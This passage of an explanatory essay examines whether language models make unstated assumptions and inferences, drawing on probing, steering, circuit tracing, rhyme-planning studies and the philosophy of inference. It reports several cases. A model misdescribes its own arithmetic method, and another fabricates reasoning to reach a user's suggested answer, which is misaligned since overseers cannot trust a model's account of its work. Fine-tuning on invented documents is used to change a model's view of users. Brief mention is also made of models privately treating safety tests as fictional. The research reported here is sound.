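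Of all the work on unstated assumptions about users, this comes closest to passing test 4, because an internal state carries the information and changing it changes the reply. But the state might represent only "emotional conversation", which would also make replies warmer without any view of what this user wants. Cheng and colleagues checked whether a steered model also describes the user differently, much as the month had to change along with the weekday in the date example. The stated assumptions moved steadily in the expected direction for 17 of the 27 probes on Llama-70B and 15 of the 36 on Llama-8B, so for many probes steering didn't reliably change what the model said about the user.

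Cheng and colleagues write that their results don't establish "a unique internal assumption state", because an unidentified factor may explain them, or the directions may capture features of language that go along with the assumption. They also say that their use of "assumptions" is shorthand and doesn't imply cognitive abilities.

### Comfort from people, information from machines

If models do take users to want comfort, they may have learned this from how people talk to each other. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 48 messages that implicitly ask for reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?", and checked them by hand. One group of people judged what kind of support the asker wanted, and 94% of their answers were reassurance or sympathy. Another group imagined sending the same messages to an AI system and said what support they would expect. Only 58% of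 their answers were reassurance or sympathy, and nearly all the rest were information. For 50 of the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models gave both sets of messages average validation-seeking scores above 0.72.

In that case, a model that learned from human conversation would start with the wrong probability for its own users, as a model trained mostly on American text would for a British user's dates. But the two groups answered different questions, since one said what another person was seeking and the other said what they themselves would expect to get. Someone with a headache may want comfort from a chatbot but expect only a list of symptoms. Even in the AI group, most answers were reassurance or sympathy, so a model that assumes users want these would be right more often than not.

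### The same prompts on altered models

Training a model on text about its users can change what it says about them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on different sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The sets covered the same tasks but gave the users different motives. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. Two further sets described users who pursued legitimate goals of their own or who only wanted to finish a task.

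Kumar and colleagues then gave each copy 300 requests for advice, using Cheng and colleagues' prompts. One user didn't feel like helping her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and sought emotional balance. The copy trained on exploitative users described someone using the repair "as a tool for emotional leverage". That copy's descriptions included words for manipulation, deception or taking advantage for 36% of the requests, compared with at most 8% for any other model. Since the messages were the same, the difference came from the training. What the copy had learned about users in general corresponds to the 70% of month-first users in the invented date calculation.

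The link between stated beliefs and validating replies appeared in four of the five models. The correlation was 0.31 in the original model, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in replies, and between 0.15 and 0.35 in three of the copies. In the copy trained on exploitative users it was −0.02, and the belief that the user was right predicted validating replies instead (0.35). None of these figures compares directly with Cheng and colleagues' 0.62 for emotional support, which isn't among the four scored beliefs Kumar and colleagues describe.

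One explanation for the missing link is that the altered copy uses the same belief differently. A model that expects people to exploit it may conclude that a user wants validation and then withhold that validation. The altered copy's replies were the least sycophantic of all. The training may also have weakened the connection between the copy's statements and its behavior, since it lowered the models' scores on several standard benchmarks.

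Another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments fits the second explanation better. They asked the models to judge the intent behind requests and, separately, to choose how much to help. The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. Yet on a scale from 0 (refuse) to 1 (help directly), it scored 0.79 on these requests, close to the original model's 0.87. On malicious requests it helped more than the original, scoring 0.27 against 0.03. Someone who really believed most users were exploitative would probably help them less.

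### Does asking reveal an assumption or create one?

All of these models pass test 2 in the sense that they can state an assumption about the user, but they do so because the prompt requires it and sets its form. A model that must name three mental models will name three, even if it would otherwise have answered without settling on any. Answering "How many calories should I eat a day?" may require some view of the user, but not a number for how much the user wants to belong to a group.

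Asking a model to score its assumptions about the user also changes what it writes next. Cheng and colleagues found that replies written after the scores were as sycophantic as ordinary replies or more so. In simulated conversations of 20 turns, the scores that rose from turn to turn rose faster when the model could see its earlier scores, so writing an assumption down can strengthen it. These results show that writing the assumption has effects, but they don't meet test 3, which requires changing its content. An experimenter would let the model write "emotional support: 0.85", replace the number with 0.1, and see whether the reply became less comforting. Cheng and colleagues report no such experiment.

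The probes provide the best evidence that asking a model about its assumptions reveals something. They read the model's internal states from the user's message, so the information was there whether or not anyone asked. They can't show that the model would have used it as an assumption in an ordinary reply.

With the date question, an experimenter can separate the two possibilities by copying the conversation before asking anything. One copy gets the question "Which date do you take 05/06/2026 to be?" and the other gets "What weekday is it?" Neither answer can influence the other. Suppose the model gives each copy the month-first reading with probability 0.6 and the day-first reading with probability 0.4. Two independent answers then agree with probability

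0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A model that answers both questions in one conversation will agree with itself nearly every time, because its second answer can draw on the first. If agreement were almost 100% within one conversation but 52% between copies, that would mean the question had created most of the consistency. If agreement were close to 100% in both cases, that would mean the model already had a default that the question revealed.

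Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that models tend to treat messages about personal conflicts as requests for comfort even before anyone asks about their assumptions, since the word "validation" turned up unprompted and steering along the related directions changed the replies. What a model states about a particular user is less trustworthy. The model may have formed that view only when it had to write one, as people sometimes come up with a reason only when a friend asks why they answered "Wednesday".

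## Do inference-like steps happen inside the model?

A probe can find only the steps that researchers trained it to look for. Circuit tracing, a method developed by researchers at Anthropic, starts from a model's answer and works back to the internal steps that produced it. For the date question, it might show whether a model goes through "6 May" to get from 05/06/2026 to "Wednesday".

### How circuit tracing works

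Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a network of artificial neurons then processes the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the neurons with features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Training minimises

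loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The first term is large when the features copy the neurons badly, and the second is large when many features are active at once. A larger λ gives a copy that is easier to read but less accurate.

Researchers put the features in place of the neurons to build a replacement model, which roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same most probable next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones. To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction for whatever the features miss and keep attention fixed at its original values. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt, though the replacement may still compute them differently.

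The researchers then draw a graph of how the features influence one another. The influence of one feature on another is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and a feature is active when its incoming influences add up to more than its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has a threshold of 1 and receives 1.2 from "Texas", 0.6 from "say a capital" and 0.3 directly from "Dallas". The total is 2.1, so the feature is active. Without "Texas" the total is 0.9, so the feature switches off.

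Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, including features, and keeps about 80% of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand and label them. Because the graph describes the copy, they test it by suppressing or activating the same features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

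Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. If the word "colour" made a model read a date as day-first by changing which tokens it attended to, the graph would not show that.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

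The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" together with "capital" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model named something that wasn't a capital.

The researchers also ran the same question about Oakland to get a set of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas question, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the suppression experiments. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which pushes the model into states it would not reach by itself, and many kinds of damage could change an answer. Damage is a much weaker explanation when the answer becomes the capital of the state whose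 features they activated.

The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used the two-step path and a shortcut at once.

The step from Texas to Austin fits the working definition of inference, since the state supports the conclusion about the capital and changing the state changes the conclusion. The model passes test 4 for this question. The step from Dallas to Texas also contains a small unstated assumption. Oregon and Georgia each have a Dallas too, and the prompt doesn't specify which one is meant, though the answer depends on it. Nearly every reader would make the same assumption, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model would drop it for a user who had just been writing about Oregon.

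### A diagnosis that the prompt doesn't name

Another prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, two key signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

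The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, but features for it were active. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question was about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those other disorders.

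Here the model infers a probable diagnosis from the symptoms, and a useful question from the diagnosis. It doesn't assume the diagnosis, because asking about another symptom leaves it open, much as asking "Did you mean 6 May or 5 June?" leaves the date open. If the model had recommended a treatment for preeclampsia without naming the condition, it would have made an unstated assumption.

Those were textbook symptoms, and the graph was harder to read when the case was less clear. For a man of 45 with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good question because it helps to tell heart failure from a blocked artery. But the features for a blocked artery received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

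### The end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

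Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break in the carrot couplet made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the rhyme, promoting the comparison that begins with "like". In 25 other poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the next line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model set the next line in a meadow so that it could end with "green". In the carrot couplet, the same kind of intervention at any other token had no effect.

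Choosing "rabbit" as the rhyme is neither an assumption nor an inference, because the model doesn't take anything to be true by choosing it. But the choice is a plan, and a hypothetical pure text-completer wouldn't have one, since it would have no "rabbit" to suppress at the line break. The plan wasn't fully settled, since "habit" was also active.

### How the model adds and how it says it adds

To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the answer as near 92. The other found the last digit from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

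When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers also traced how the model got the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths, with no sign of a carried 1. They point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do sums by a different process.

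Adding the two numbers is a small inference from them to their total. The explanation the model gave after answering is neither an inference nor an assumption behind the answer.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model had to supply the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This sum works only if the journal publishes one volume a year, which isn't stated in the citation. The researchers describe features for the founding date and the addition, but none for that premise. It seems to be part of the method, like the day-first default in the date extractor.

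In another case, the model wrote out steps to fit an answer it already had. It was asked to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine internally. The prompt said the user had worked the problem out and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph shows that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new answer. When the problem was one it could do, the square root of 0.64, it calculated the answer whatever the user suggested.

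Working backwards from what a user says can be good reasoning. If a user writes "05/06/2026 is a Friday, isn't it?", the word "Friday" is good evidence that they put the day first, so a model can reasonably infer the date order from it. Working backwards from a user's opinion about the value of a cosine is a mistake, because the value doesn't depend on what the user thinks.

### A familiar name

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku made an unstated assumption about its own knowledge when it hallucinated, or made something up. Features that lead the model to reply that it can't answer seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and features for a known person or topic suppress them. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it has no record of Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When they activated the "known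 answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a sport at random.

When the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. The model apparently recognised the name, which made it less likely to admit that it didn't know the answer. Suppressing those features eventually made it decline. The model took for granted that it could answer, the question didn't settle whether it could, and the reply depended on it. This meets the definition of an assumption, and the assumption was false.

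The evidence is limited because the researchers had to change the features much more than they vary naturally, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### How often the method gives a usable picture

Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

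These cases show that inference-like steps can happen inside a model, but not that they are common. A failed trace isn't evidence that the steps are absent, because the method can miss steps that occur. The results also come from a single model, now two years old, and outsiders can't examine its internals.

### Do other models choose a rhyme in advance?

Several groups have since looked for planning in open-weight models, mostly with simpler methods. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the state at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme of the second line in all 23 models.

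They also tested whether the words in the middle of a line make the rhyme more likely. After a line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model finish the second line. In every model, the new ending had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

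Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, came to a narrower conclusion. They ran a model on two prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "doom" and "dread", and copied the internal state at one token from the second run into the first. If the model then rhymed with "dread", the copied state carried the rhyme. The table shows how often that happened, in per cent, when they copied the states of all layers at once:

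| Model | State copied at the rhyme word | State copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Of the 14 models in the study, only Gemma-3-27B used the state at the line break. In that model, the rhyme information moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the next line, so most of these large models had the information at the line break but didn't use it there. The rates come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large for the small sample to matter much.

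The two studies agree on most of their measurements. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2. The studies disagree about what steering at the rhyme word shows. Suppose a poet improvises each line and looks back at "brick" only when choosing the last word. If someone secretly changes "brick" to "pain", the poet will rhyme with "pain" without having planned anything. Steering at the rhyme word is a change of this kind, so its success in all 23 models doesn't show that they plan.

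The test with the deleted word is better evidence for Maar and colleagues' view, because the improvising poet's lines wouldn't lead towards the rhyme. But a model could also produce such lines by looking back at the rhyme word at every step, without choosing "trick" in advance. Ma and Rui measured only whether the last word rhymed, so their results aren't evidence against this. The available evidence suggests that many models take the rhyme into account while writing the line, but few store it at the line break as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

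Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. They argue that being able to read a future word from a model's internal state is not enough, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and does no planning.

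The simplest task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so a model that writes "an" must already represent something like "accountant". The two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where needed. Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, even in middle-sized models that usually failed. The smaller models could also work out that one dog was left, but they didn't use that answer to choose the verb and would write "there are 1 dog".

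The model infers "accountant" from financial records before it writes the noun, as its choice of the article "an" shows. In rhyming couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues found more preparation in such models because their test counts any tendency towards the rhyme sound, whatever its cause.

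How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. Probes that Ma and Rui trained on ordinary text predicted eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. On programming problems, Gemma switched between planning and improvising from one problem to the next, and sometimes from one token to the next.

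These results matter for test 4 because a model might store its reading of 05/06/2026 at the question mark, or it might look back at the digits whenever it needs the date. In the second case, changing the state only at the question mark would have no effect, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model has no reading. Relying on a probe there could lead to the opposite mistake, as the line breaks show.

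### Words the model is ready to say

If someone asks a person who has silently read a date as 6 May which day they took it to be, they can usually say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states of this kind, which a model could put into words although it hasn't. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the state at one layer affects the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts, which gives a table of numbers J for each layer. For an internal state h, the lens computes

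readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W turns a final-layer state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers as the model does, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging removes links between a state and a word that hold in only one prompt. Without it, a state could score highly for "June" just because of how one sentence continued.

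When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also showed the model detecting a bug in code and identifying suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. Readings in the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and in the last few layers they became predictions of the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model also reasons with these states. When the states were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the states to the brain activity a person can describe and control, unlike the circuits that adjust posture. The comparison would fit the addition case, where the model may have been unable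 to describe its real method.

The researchers then tested whether the states behind a model's words also guide its actions. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations even when nobody interrupted it, though the training hadn't targeted that behaviour. After training, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens in those situations, and removing the corresponding states largely undid the improvement.

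Some of these states are good candidates for unstated assumptions. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when the model hadn't written that the scene was invented. As in Anthropic's earlier steering experiments, removing those states could bring out harmful behaviour. "Halfway" is an inference, because it follows from the count so far.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. They take no position on whether such states involve experience, and *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, also says the result doesn't settle that question. The basic lens finds only concepts that are single tokens. "Month-first" probably isn't one, so a model's reading of 05/06/2026 might show up only as "American", "June" or "May", which is also a common verb.

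## Are these steps inference or association?

A model might go from "colour" to "British" and from "British" to "Friday" in the way that people go from "salt" to "pepper". People make that step because the two words occur together so often that one brings the other to mind, which psychologists call an association. Under the working definition, a step is an inference only if the thinker reaches the conclusion because other information supports it. Philosophers disagree about what this "because" requires.

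### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) starts with someone who has lost their keys. The keys are in the bag or the jacket, and they aren't in the jacket, so they're in the bag. Boghossian (2014) holds that this is an inference only if the person takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. He calls this requirement the taking condition. He contrasts the inference with a habitually depressed man who thinks that he is having fun and immediately afterwards that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the man doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering, so he hasn't inferred anything.

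Boghossian thinks the condition also explains why we blame people for reasoning badly, and why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. Without a proof, nobody can see that the axioms support the theorem. A model that moved from British spelling to the day-first reading would meet the condition only if it also represented, in some way, that the spelling supports that reading.

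In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies objects that this rules out too much. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have worked out who is there, and so does a dog that grabs its ball to play, but neither is likely to have a concept of support.

The condition may also lead to an infinite regress of a kind that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If taking is a belief, the thinker has to combine the belief that British spelling supports a day-first date with the premise that this message has British spelling, and conclude that the date is day-first. That is itself an inference, so it needs a further taking. Some philosophers propose instead that taking is an intuition, which needs no justification of its own, and Boghossian adopted this view in 2018. McHugh and Way had already objected that it is unclear how an intuition gets anyone to a conclusion without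 more reasoning. Wright (2012), in a comment on Boghossian, concludes that philosophers should drop the condition.

Smithies also doubts that the taking condition separates inference from association. Suppose the depressed man takes the fact that he is having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and that this sets off, by mere association, the belief that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that belief. If the same process had instead produced the belief that the world is full of suffering, he would have met the taking condition but would still have reached the belief by association.

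McHugh and Way keep a weaker idea, that people who infer treat their premises as if they supported the conclusion. People can do this without thinking about support, but they are still open to criticism. For example, it is irrational to expect to pass a test because of a horoscope while judging that the horoscope is no evidence. The difference between treating and taking also matters for assumptions. A model that answers "Friday" treats the date as day-first, and so does the date extractor with its fixed default, but the answer alone doesn't show that either system represents the date as day-first.

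### Rules or resemblance

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, want an account that covers fast, unconscious inferences. In one of their examples, you are absorbed in a book when the door of your flat opens, and a moment later you believe that your roommate is home. Your roommate is seldom there, and the landlord opens the door more often, but you know that the landlord is abroad. An association would have suggested the landlord, so you seem to have inferred, without noticing, that it was your roommate.

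They also cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q easier to process, but seeing q instead did not make p easier to process. This difference is expected if people apply a logical rule, but not if they simply associate p with q.

On this account, a transition is an inference if the thoughts have parts arranged in a structure, like the words of a sentence, and the mind has a built-in rule that responds to that structure whatever the thoughts are about. From "the writer is British" and "if the writer is British, the day comes first", such a rule produces "the day comes first". Going straight from "British" to "the day comes first" is not an inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that someone who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" makes an inference only if they use the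 knowledge that red things are coloured. So the step from "Texas" to "Austin" that circuit tracing found may be an association by their standard, even though "Texas" does support the answer "Austin".

Cameron Buckner, one of the two philosophers who described the redescription fallacy, uses a less demanding standard for inference in a 2019 paper. He thinks the simplest inferences are judgements that a new case resembles earlier ones. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) retells his example of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. A lioness there treats a giraffe as prey when it is stuck in the sand, though she would otherwise treat it as dangerous.

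The date 05/06/2026 is similarly ambiguous. If a model interprets it as May in one message and June in another because the messages resemble different texts it learned from, Buckner could count that as an inference even if the model has no rule about date formats.

### An argument that models don't think

Gottlieb and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argued in 2024:

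1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models don't think.

A rational thinker, in the sense used here, makes mostly correct inferences, and an inference is correct if its premises entail its conclusion or are evidence for it. Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by arguing that a model's starting beliefs would always be about patterns of tokens. "The word 'Wednesday' usually follows questions like this one" doesn't support "6 May is a Wednesday", so a model that inferred one from the other would be confusing words with the things they stand for. If its conclusions were also about tokens, it would at best infer correctly about tokens.

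To support the first premise, they imagine a thinker who never responds correctly to evidence, and say it would be better to suppose that this isn't a thinker at all.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise, because a bad inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Inferring is a way of thinking, so if models were irrational, they would still be thinking. All three accounts of inference allow for bad inferences. People can take a poor premise to support a conclusion, a mind could have a faulty built-in rule, and a lioness can misjudge the depth of the sand and get kicked.

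The comparison with the maths teacher is weak because the pupil presumably gets other answers right, while Stoljar and Zhang's imagined thinker never does. Their second premise is easier to doubt. Inferring that a model's states can only be about tokens because it was trained on token statistics comes close to the redescription fallacy. That claim also fits badly with the circuit-tracing experiments, in which the "Texas" and "California" features behaved as if they stood for places.

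### Extinction, counterconditioning and reasons

Gottlieb and colleagues defend the possibility that models think, but argue that any thinking models do is probably only association. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world, and look at how one state leads to another.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test for telling inference from association comes from psychology. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, and vomit, and from then on the smell makes you feel sick. Learning that somebody had poisoned that portion, and that the fish was not to blame, doesn't help much. An association weakens through extinction, which means meeting the smell repeatedly without getting sick, or through counterconditioning, which means linking the smell to something with the opposite value. An inference, by contrast, responds to reasons. In their example, someone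 who learns that bananas are really red, and that every yellow one was part of an elaborate prank, stops inferring that a thing is yellow from its being a banana.

Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a transition is probably an association if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change it. They then go through the ways of changing what a model does.

| Change | Their example | Their classification |
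|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" reads Wikipedia and starts to follow "sleep" with "peacefully" | Extinction |
| Fine-tuning | Low ratings stop a model from writing "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Changing settings | A higher temperature makes the answers to "Where is Paris?" more varied | Not a direct change |
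| Chatting | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas, to a model that calls it the Texan capital | Not a response to a reason |

They compare changing a model's temperature to putting electrodes in somebody's brain so that thoughts of food interrupt their arithmetic. The electrodes would disturb inferences and associations alike, so the disruption is no evidence of which was there before.

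The same objection applies to the training rows. Training can alter any transition in a network, including one that follows a rule. Wu and colleagues' network learned both its shortcuts and its general procedure through training. A pupil who learns long division from marked exercises also learns through repetition and correction, yet ends up following a rule. So training's ability to change a model's answer doesn't show that the answer came from an association. The argument depends on the claim that reasons can't change the answer, and chat is where a model is given reasons.

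### Is "the writer is British" a reason for the model?

Gottlieb and colleagues admit that models can appear to respond to reasons, as when a model changes its answer from "Wednesday" to "Friday" after the user adds "The writer is British". They also grant that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like associative learning. For example, a model shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 continues with 9 for 4, as if it had found the rule y = 2x + 1.

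Gottlieb and colleagues argue that this isn't a response to a reason, because acting for a reason requires believing it. Vegetables are healthy, which is a reason to eat them, but somebody may eat them only to please their parents. To eat them because they are healthy, a person has to believe that they are. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are lasting states stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Chatting leaves the weights unchanged, so in their view the model can't come to believe that the writer is British and can't answer "Friday" for that reason.

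They also consider whether the new sentence might work by directing the model's attention. According to the philosopher Susanna Siegel, we can judge attention as rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when an employer skips parts of a CV because of a conclusion drawn from prejudice. To apply this to a model, we would already need to know that it makes inferences.

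The best reply is that a belief needn't last to serve as a reason. People with severe amnesia can't form new lasting memories, but they can still follow an argument for a few minutes and change their minds. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. A model's internal states during a conversation could serve as such judgements without any change to its weights. If the sentence produced a state representing the writer as British, and that state caused the switch to "Friday", it would be odd to deny that the model had responded to the information just because it would later forget it.

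The argument from weights also rules out chat behaviour as evidence. By this argument, a model with frozen weights would not count as responding to reasons even if it replied perfectly to every reason it was given. Gottlieb and colleagues present their approach as a behavioural test, but here the outcome depends on a theory of belief instead.

Still, the switch to "Friday" doesn't show that the model inferred anything. A dog that has learned that a bell means food, except when a light is on, will stop salivating at the bell as soon as the light comes on, without further training or reasoning. The model may likewise have stored two links, one from American cues to month-first dates and one from British cues to day-first dates, and the user's sentence may simply activate the second.

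A better case is one where the familiar words stay the same and only the reason changes. For example, a user might write either of these:

- "She's British, but her phone writes dates in the style of the country where she bought it, and she bought it in Chicago."
- "She bought her phone in Chicago, but it writes dates in the style of its owner's country, and she's British."

The answer should be "Wednesday" for the first message and "Friday" for the second. Both messages mention Britain, Chicago and a phone, so linking any of these words to a date order would push both answers the same way. To get both right, a model has to take account of how the parts of each message fit together. One success could come from luck or word order, but regular success with new messages of this kind would be hard to explain by links between words. Such success would be close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum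 mean by a response to reasons.

Gottlieb and colleagues' contrast between association and inference would no longer distinguish the two if someone stretched "association" to cover links between whole arrangements of facts and their consequences. Association could then do everything the banana example was meant to show only inference can do.

### Reasoning in the mechanical sense

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, asks only whether a system can produce reasonable inferences on many subjects without having memorised them, and he thinks language models clearly can. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would roll towards the lower side and perhaps off the edge, depending on the slope and the friction. Rothschild calls this unsophisticated but cogent. The answer also rests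 on the unstated assumption that the roll is on its side, since a roll standing on its end probably wouldn't move.

Rothschild compares this with an imaginary "fluent idiot" that writes good English but can't draw conclusions. When asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. Language models do much better, so they must be good at more than language.

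Rothschild suggests that language makes such inferences manageable because it leaves out irrelevant detail, so there is far less to predict. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. He claims that only AI systems trained on language reason well across many subjects, and adds that a system trained on video alone could prove him wrong. Some people object that models lack the mental states needed for reasoning. Rothschild replies that they are using the word in another sense. He means producing reasonable inferences, "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out".

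Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that models produce good explanations but deny that the models reach them by reasoning. They discuss abduction, which is inference from an effect to its probable cause. For example, you may conclude from a wet lawn that it rained, although somebody might have left a sprinkler on. In the date example, a person who sees "colour" and concludes that the writer is British is also using abduction.

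Floridi and colleagues argue that models only appear to infer explanations, because their training text is full of explanations written by people. We see smoke and infer a real fire, whereas a model outputs "fire" because "smoke" and "fire" often occur together as effect and cause. Floridi and colleagues concede that a model asked for a possible cause of smoke will answer "fire", and that choosing the next word is a kind of inference, though a "purely statistical" one.

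Some of their claims can be tested. They say that correlations in the data alone drive the process, with no deliberate testing of hypotheses. But in the circuit-tracing case of preeclampsia, a diagnosis that the prompt didn't name shaped the model's next question. That is more than the bare correlation between words that their smoke example suggests, though it isn't deliberate testing. They also say that models always offer an explanation where a person might admit uncertainty. This fits the research agents, which rarely asked about missing details, but training has made models ask more often, so the behavior may be a learned habit rather than a fixed limit.

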